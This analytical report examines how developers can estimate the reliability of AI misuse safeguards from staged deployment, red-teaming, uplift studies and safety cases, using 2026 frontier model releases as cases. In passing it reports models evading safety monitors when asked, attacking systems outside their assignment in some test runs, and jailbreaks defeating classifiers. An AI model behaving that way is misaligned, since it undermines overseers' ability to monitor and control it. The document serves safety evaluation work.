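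People always know something about a real system before they test it, and that knowledge can improve the odds, but their confidence then comes mostly from what they already knew than from the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

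Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because frequent faults tend to show up first, and later repairs remove rarer ones and so improve the system less. In one command and control system, raising the average time between failures from 289 to 1,054 units, less than fourfold, meant increasing total testing time from 6,380 to 74,364 units, almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

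This comparison makes AI safeguards look more reliable than they are, because no one chooses a flight computer's inputs to expose its faults. A fault that would appear by chance once in 5,000 years may never matter on an aircraft, but an attacker who finds the equivalent weakness in a classifier can exploit it immediately and repeatedly.

Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the only way to be confident that a fix did no damage seems to be to run the system for a long time again. A developer that retrains its classifier every few weeks therefore can't simply add up the disaster-free months across versions.

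The developer's own track record gives limited assurance. Suppose each release either meets the required standard or doesn't, independently and with the same unknown probability. If all values of that probability are equally likely at first, the expected chance that the next release succeeds after *n* successes and no failures is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes, the ninth release would still have a 10% chance of failing. For AI, the chance of failure is probably higher because each release is more capable than the last. The developer may also not know that the earlier releases met the standard, only that nothing terrible followed.

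Layered safeguards also help less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Engineers have had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Experiments found that this helped, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose one attack in 50 is hard, and each of two classifiers misses half of the hard attacks and none of the others. Each classifier then misses 1% of all attacks. If their misses were independent, both would miss one attack in 10,000, but even if chance alone decides which hard attacks each one misses, both miss one in 200.

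Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers achieved such extreme dependability, they wouldn't know it until the software had been used a very great deal. One way to avoid this problem is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on one piece of software that much. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

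### Extending use in steps

A developer might answer that it doesn't need to prove a model safe for a billion sessions before releasing it. It can start with limited access, watch for problems, and expand access if nothing goes wrong. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft. A new type might make about 1,000 test flights, while the fleet might eventually make 100 million or more. But at certification, regulators only need confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those six months then provide the evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

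Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how far each step can go, using self-driving vehicles as their example. They start from a prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults and so will never cause a mishap. If it does have one, they assume the worst case, a fault that shows up rarely enough to have probably stayed hidden so far but often enough to appear soon.

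Suppose the prior probability that a system is faultless is 90%, and the operator wants to run it for five times as long as it has already run safely. In the worst case, a fault would have had about a 69% chance of staying hidden so far, so the clean record reduces the probability of such a fault from 10% to about 7%. If present, that fault has about an 84% chance of causing a mishap during the extension. Multiplying 7% by 84% gives about a 6% chance of a mishap, so the operator can be 94% confident that there will be none.

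Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future use for which the required confidence holds. The table gives some of their results for an operator who requires 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence that the system will never cause a mishap | Confidence horizon, as a multiple of past safe use |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 93% | 10 |
| 95% | 100 |

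The last row shows a developer going from ten million sessions to a billion. To end up 95% confident, the developer must be almost 95% confident before counting the clean sessions, so those sessions add almost nothing. They add more when the increase is modest, which is the method's main appeal.

The horizon also gets shorter in calendar time as use grows. With a multiple of five, the horizon after one safe year is another five years if the fleet stays the same size, but only about a year and a half if the fleet has grown steadily from zero and keeps growing at the same pace. AI models can spread much faster than vehicles. Suppose a model handles a million sessions during a two-month restricted release, then ten million a day once it is open to the public. A horizon of five million sessions would last twelve hours.

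The method depends on several assumptions:

- Each use is independent of the others and has the same probability of a mishap.
- Neither the system nor the way people use it changes.
- Future uses come from the same mix of situations as past ones.
- The prior confidence has good grounds.

Bishop and colleagues expect these to hold best for vehicles doing well-understood work in closed places such as mines. Cars on public roads are a harder case, partly because manufacturers keep updating them, so the method suits only their early operation.

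An adversary violates all of these assumptions because he chooses new requests in response to earlier failures. A new technique also changes how people use the system, and once it is public, a hostile request can go from almost certain to fail to almost certain to succeed overnight. The prior confidence is also hard to justify. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it accepted that it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks, so it could hardly claim a 90% chance that its safeguards contain no dangerous fault.

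Bishop and colleagues also allow a weaker starting point, confidence that the chance of a mishap is very small rather than zero. This helps with accidents, but the chance that a request leads to misuse depends on who is making the requests and what they have learned, as well as on the safeguard. The method therefore suits some of the model's own failures with honest users, such as deleting the wrong files, better than it suits attacks. Its qualitative advice to take small steps and wait between them still applies to both, because a smaller release limits exposure if the safeguards fail.

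Later research relaxes some of these assumptions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that reuses evidence after a change to the vehicle, provided there is reason to think the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) similarly reuses evidence when a vehicle moves to a new setting. In its example, 200 clean scenarios in the new setting alone supported 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised this to about 89.9%, where it levelled off.

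The example relied on an assumption linking the two settings, which the study justified by noting that adverse scenarios were rarer in the new setting (9%) than in the old one (14%). Moving from a restricted to a general release normally makes them more common, because access expands from vetted users to a public that includes attackers. A developer would need some other reason to apply evidence from the restricted release to the general one.

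### Forecasting rare outputs from a small sample

The analysis so far counts each session as either a failure or not. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each request. A language model's answers vary at random, so a request that it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. They use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour. A developer can estimate this by sending the request many times, or sometimes by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

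Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, because most requests have tiny ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores in a test sample. They then fit a straight line relating each of these scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the score that one request in 100,000 would reach, even if the sample had only 1,000 requests. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as the worst flood in a century, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

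Invented numbers show what the line implies.

| Rarity of the request | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Each time the requests become ten times rarer, the number of zeros in the odds of a harmful answer halves, for example from one in 100 to one in 10. A developer that tried each of 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no harmful answer, and by the rule of three could have concluded only that the rate was below 0.3%. The forecast is that among 100,000 requests, one will probably produce a harmful answer about one time in ten.

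To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model without the usual refusal training write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with actual results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they predicted the riskiest of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. In the fuller results, 72% of forecasts of the riskiest request were that close. Some large misses raised the typical error in those forecasts to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that extrapolates from the average request.

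A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous error, because a developer relying on it would think the worst request safer than it is. The method leans towards caution, but its forecasts were still too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is easy to compute but only a rough stand-in for useful help. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of its tries.

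This improves on counting failures. OpenAI counts them by replaying old conversations, which can't be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Jones and colleagues can in principle estimate rarer failures because their method learns from requests that almost failed. However, they tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the line is still fitted to only ten points.

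The more important limit is that the forecast applies only if later requests come from the same source as the sample. In the misuse tests, a model wrote all the requests for a topic from one set of instructions, and nobody changed tactics after a refusal. The forecast therefore covers the strangest request that this source would eventually produce, but not a technique that somebody invents later, because no request in the sample resembles it. For example, extrapolating from the bounty hunters' attempts on Anthropic's two-check classifier system would have predicted the results of more attempts like theirs, but not the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found.

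Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, and they did not study how accurate the forecasts remain when the requests change. They suggest that developers also use the method during deployment, tracking the highest elicitation probability in their traffic and forecasting how much longer the model can run at low risk. Updating the forecast with new traffic would make it less sensitive to gradual changes, but a new jailbreak may work before the developer has a second example of it.

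### Where use is informative

Frequent, low-damage misuse is easier to measure. Suppose one session in 2,000 produces spam despite the safeguards. Ten million sessions then include 5,000 such cases. Even if the developer notices only one in ten, it has about 500 transcripts to learn from. Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 45, though it will vary more if a few large spammers account for most of the cases. If the developer changes the safeguards and the count drops to 250, it can be confident that the spam really decreased, provided it is still noticing the same share. It doesn't need to know the total to see the change.

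Developers can also recover from mistakes in their rules on spam. A developer can loosen a rule for a month, find that spam doubles, and tighten it again. OpenAI's pilot of longer GPT-3 outputs was an experiment of this kind. Nobody could responsibly run a similar experiment on help with biological weapons, because the first clear result might be an attack.

Seeing some failures can support more confidence in a system's safety than seeing none. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examined what an assessor can conclude about a self-driving car when the outcomes of successive tests may depend on each other. In its example, when some failures were observed, confidence in a very low failure rate could approach certainty as the mileage grew. One plausible reason is that an unbroken run of successes could mean either that the car is safe or that the tests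 keep repeating the same easy conditions. Occasional failures show that the tests can expose failures, so an assessor can then see how rare they are.

A developer worried about rare catastrophes may therefore want to count more common events that tend to precede them. Bishop and colleagues note that safety engineers can study potential accidents, such as a vehicle breaking its safety limits, instead of waiting for actual ones. For a model, the equivalent might be minor jailbreaks that breach only the safety margin, which may be common enough to track from month to month. But to estimate the number of universal jailbreaks from the number of minor ones, the developer would need to know the ratio between them, and it has seen too few universal jailbreaks to estimate that ratio well.

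## What other evidence should decide whether to widen access?

Before a developer gives more people access to a model, it needs evidence about things it can't learn from real-world use, such as how many people would try to build a weapon and how much the model would help them. It also needs a way to combine that evidence with what it has learned from use. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular setting.

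Google DeepMind describes two kinds of safety case for misuse in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help someone cause the harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is capable enough but argues that safeguards keep people from misusing it. An inability case might have covered much of the cyber risk from Opus 4.7, but a Mythos-class model needs a control case.

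### From hours of effort to a level of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a control case for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a fixed threshold. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work towards the harm.

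The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests like those a real attacker would need to make. Red teamers then try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each person succeeds with and how long it takes.

It measures the effect of account bans separately, because red teamers who keep losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team works out how long a banned person would need to get a new account past the identity checks.

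The next step is to estimate how many people would make that effort and how often they would succeed. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from one success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of succeeding after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the model and once for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

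Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes *Q* useful requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days, and getting those requests past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days. Then

*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without them.

In words, the attacker gets just as far, but later, and some attackers give up first.

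The table shows a simplified case with invented numbers, in which each day of useful work with the model requires two more days of getting past the safeguards. A user would therefore get as much done in nine months with the protected model as in three months with the unprotected one.

| Time people are willing to spend | Attempts per year | Success rate without the model | With the unprotected model | With the safeguards |
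|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 9 months | 1 | 1% | 15% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.013 | 0.27 | 0.045 |

With safeguards, the model adds 0.045 − 0.013 = 0.032 successes per year, or about one every 31 years. Without them, it would add about one every four years. A developer that set its threshold at one extra success every 20 years could release the model with safeguards.

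That result depends heavily on the number of attempts. With 16 attempts per year instead of 10, split among the three groups in the same proportions, the protected model would add slightly more than one success every 20 years and fail the test. Nobody can tell from a model's logs whether the true number is 10 or 16.

The developer also has to plan for safeguards failing after release. If someone published a universal jailbreak, the risk in the example would climb towards that of the unprotected model, which is five times the threshold. It would rise gradually, because attackers would still need weeks or months to finish their work. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this with their own illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. Their hypothetical developer commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within one month, so it would act in time.

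Work on the safety case therefore continues after release. The developer keeps paying red teamers, who may also search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, and updates the estimate with what they find.

### Which inputs use can supply

Deployment evidence bears on some of these inputs much more than on others.

| Input | What use can supply | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Only the attempts that the developer notices | Threat experts, past cases |
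| How long people persist | Some evidence from accounts it has caught | Threat experts |
| Success rate without the model | Nothing | Experts, uplift studies |
| Success rate with the unprotected model | Very little | Capability tests, uplift studies |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Blocked attempts and reported jailbreaks | Red teams |
| Time lost to a ban | How soon banned users return | Red teams that test identity checks |
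| Time needed to repair a weakness | Past response times | Drills |
| Damage from one success | Nothing | Experts, past disasters |

Real-world use is most informative about detection and repair. After Anthropic banned the operator of the platform for life scientists, the operator returned within days, so Anthropic learned roughly how short a delay the ban had caused.

Moving from restricted to general release mostly changes the number of attempts to misuse the model. Vetted users may make almost none, while the public includes everyone who would try. General release also lets far more people look for jailbreaks, and Clymer and colleagues point out that someone who means no harm may find one and share it. The developer can't measure either change during a restricted release, so it has to estimate both.

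The method has limits that matter for the 2026 models. It covers only novices, whereas Anthropic's concern in biology was well-resourced groups. Such groups could hire people as skilled as the red team. The method also assumes an attack takes a long time. The criminals who went from first access to bulk data theft within hours would have finished long before a one-month deadline, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem. Their simulation assumes a published jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers, which seems optimistic.

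Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than no model. The final number probably deserves little trust. But a developer that uses the method has to write down how many attackers it expects, and other people can then dispute that estimate.

### Uplift studies, red teams and government tests

Researchers can measure success rates with a controlled uplift study. They randomly give some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how many in each group complete a safe stand-in for the dangerous task. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the model.

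These studies need many participants. If 7 of 50 people succeed with the model and 3 of 50 without it, the model may have more than doubled the success rate, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 percentage points. Volunteers also work for weeks at most, on a harmless task, without an attacker's motivation.

For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind used a cheaper substitute in its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. It studied several high-impact attacks, had experts estimate what each step had cost, and asked how much foreseeable AI could reduce those costs. This method shows where a model would help most, but its results depend on the experts' judgement.

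Red teams can show how long it takes to get past the safeguards, if the developer records the time. Developers often publish a refusal rate instead. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can reword a refused request and try again. If each rewording had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten would give the attacker a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and Astra's classifiers may block what the model doesn't refuse, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The hours of skilled work needed per success would be a more direct measure of how hard the safeguards are to get past.

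Government testers can use access that ordinary attackers lack to look for weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, the two sides met roughly weekly, and OpenAI provided special configurations and non-public resources. This helped the institute find failures that would have been harder for outside attackers to reproduce. In the American testing, a demonstration attack that combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI system succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day.

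Testing by outsiders with deep access to the model is useful because they don't sell the model and can repeat an attack after each repair. But deep access makes it harder to estimate real-world risk from the results. A failure that testers find in hours using inside knowledge may take a real attacker months to find. The developer should still fix it, but shouldn't assume that an attacker would find it as quickly as the testers did.

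Governments tested these models by agreement with the developers. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised government testers early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. It also offered them technical staff and computing power, and promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. None of this obliges Anthropic to wait for a favourable result before releasing a model. It released Fable 5 even though the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

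### How OpenAI widened access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 as a precaution. Machine Herald (2026) reported that the company had no "definitive evidence" that its new model could fully automate cyberattacks. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to defenders with a record of fixing flaws.

By August, OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders had two levels of access. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes Daybreak Blue as access to general-purpose models for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers models trained for riskier tasks, including building exploits. Users have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their purpose, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced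 Defensive Security Testing*.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model has critical cyber capabilities if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

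Twenty-five days later OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the definition and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for both. Experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The evidence for the safeguards included the jailbreak tests and a trap, based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which the model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. With the usual cyber safeguards off for both models, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

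OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. The company expected the public version's safeguards to block more legitimate work than it wanted in the long run, and planned to adjust them later. Anthropic took a similar approach with Fable 5, applying broad safeguards by default and fewer for vetted users.

Real-world use informed the decision mostly through the Hugging Face incident and a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which reports the simulation, also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external work with tools, but if later models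 evade monitoring without being asked, an absence of flags will be weaker evidence that they are behaving well.

On 5 November OpenAI went further and released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that, in a test with deliberately vulnerable systems nearby, the model attacked something outside its assignment in 0.07% of runs, or about one in 1,400. Its predecessor did so in 5.51%, or about one in 18. With safety instructions added, OpenAI saw no such attacks by GPT-6 Cyber.

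Only selected Daybreak Red customers got the model at first, and OpenAI planned to add the rest of that tier over the following weeks. It also gave individual researchers and more organisations early access to Astra's defensive abilities. The test results support the claim that the model will stay within its assignment, but they aren't evidence that an approved customer will choose a legitimate assignment, which depends on the vetting.

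### Google's two weeks

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to its own staff and selected testers, including cyber defenders. The defenders got it through a programme that Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes as early access for high-priority organisations such as governments, hospitals and telecoms companies. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google would widen access once it considered the model robust enough.

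Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Google opened Argon to businesses and developers who pay for its API and to Pro and Ultra subscribers, while users of the free service still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

Tulsee Doshi, who leads product for the Gemini models, had said that starting with defenders "gives us more confidence" and that it got the model to them as soon as possible. Giving defenders early access makes sense, although thirteen days is little time to fix software. Whether it could also give Google more confidence depends on what Google wanted to be confident about. Thousands of employees and a group of vetted partners could expose crashes, bad behaviour and annoying refusals in two weeks, but Google would have needed red teams to test Argon's safeguards against hostile users.

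Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* reported that before the wider release, Google was also working on safeguards against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse and taking part in the US government's voluntary review of new models. The restricted period was partly for this other work, so its length is a poor measure of how much Google learned from users.

| | First users | Later access | Stated condition for release |
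|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Small group of testers, September | More defenders and individual researchers, from November | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers, 5 November | All Daybreak Red customers, over the following weeks | OpenAI's approval of each customer |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google staff, testers and defenders, 30 September | Paying API customers and subscribers, 13 October | Google considers the model sufficiently robust |

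### What frameworks and law require

None of the conditions in the table is a number, which fits how developers write their safety frameworks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes what its members' frameworks have in common. A developer identifies severe risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if it has. Each company then has to judge which safeguards are sufficient and weigh how much the model would help defenders.

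The thresholds specify when a developer must add protection, with some precision in OpenAI's case, but not how good that protection has to be before access can widen. For example, OpenAI published Astra's 91.5% refusal rate but didn't publish a minimum rate that Astra had to reach. Google DeepMind's commitments to check for dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life and to prepare safeguards in advance also concern when to add protection.

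The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has more detailed rules on what happens after release. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks agree to keep monitoring them, for instance through user feedback and bug bounties, and to give independent evaluators access. They must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The code requires measurable criteria for acceptable risk but lets each company choose its own, which could include a numerical condition like the threshold in the worked example.

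A fixed number would have drawbacks, because a developer could train its safeguards to pass the specified test, and a limit that suits today's attackers may be wrong next year. But a developer could announce the test and the required result before seeing the data, and publicly explain any departure from them. OpenAI and Google could then still use their judgement, and outsiders could see when they had relaxed the requirement.

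### What waiting costs

Every week that defenders can't use a strong model, they lose time to find and fix flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argued that they have little time to prepare before attackers use similar abilities at scale. An early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla soon fixed many of them. Tight safeguards hinder defenders much as delay does. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

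Restricting access also slows researchers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its protein designers' work about tenfold. Nine of the 14 targets in that study yielded strong candidates for drug design. Biologists outside the company could not do such work with the public model.

The worked example gives a way to compare these losses with the harm. Suppose a month's wait would halve the risk that the protected model adds, and people will stop using the model a year from now. Releasing it today gives 12 months of benefits and an expected 0.032 extra successful attacks. Waiting gives 11 months of benefits and about 0.015 extra successful attacks. Waiting is better if one successful attack would do more harm than about 58 months of everyone's use would do good.

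A biological attack that killed a great many people could easily pass that test, while the theft of one company's data would not. This is a reason to stay cautious longer in biology than in most cybersecurity work. Anthropic did roughly this when it let the public search for software flaws but kept professional virology blocked.

When the estimates are poor, the risk of irreversible harm strengthens the case for waiting, because a developer can widen access later but can't undo an epidemic. But delay can also do permanent harm, for example if criminals shut down a hospital through a flaw that a defender with access to the model would have found. Waiting also prevents much less harm if a competitor is about to release an equally capable model with weak safeguards.

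Giving defenders access first avoids part of this conflict, because they can start repairs while few hostile people have the model. It works less well for small companies and independent researchers, who have trouble proving who they are. OpenAI's decision to admit individual researchers in November helped some of them but made vetting harder.

### Who checks the developer's judgement

Developers choose the tests, hold most of the evidence, judge whether it is sufficient, and earn money if they decide that it is. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a review of eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, notes that the evidence that matters most to a decision can stay inside the company. Developers sometimes release a model without these documents. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that critics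 said it had promised governments.

Even an honest developer can get this wrong. In the worked example, a developer that wants to release its model can justify doing so by believing there will be 10 attempts per year instead of 16, and it will have no data to show that the lower number is wrong. Clymer and colleagues advise that red teamers should hold no shares in the developer, in case they try less hard to break the safeguards. The same reasoning applies to the people who estimate the number of attackers and approve the release, and they usually work for the developer.

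Outside testers can check some of a developer's claims. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most cyber tasks, but the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. The system card includes both assessments. Testers can also keep their questions secret. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot in which the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. This secrecy prevents a developer from training its model on the test questions and lets a government test with classified material.

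An auditor who sees only finished results can't tell which tests the company left out or how it chose its assumptions. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for months, could see both. They could draw their own sample of flagged and unflagged traffic, check how the company labels it, and independently estimate the number of attackers. The UK institute's weekly work with OpenAI had some of these features, though it concerned safeguards rather than the decision to release.

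Embedded evaluators would still depend on the company for access, and those who work closely with its staff for a long time may come to share their assumptions. They would be more independent if someone else paid them and they could publish their disagreements without the company's permission. Even then, the company could release the model against their advice unless a law or contract allowed the evaluators to delay the release.
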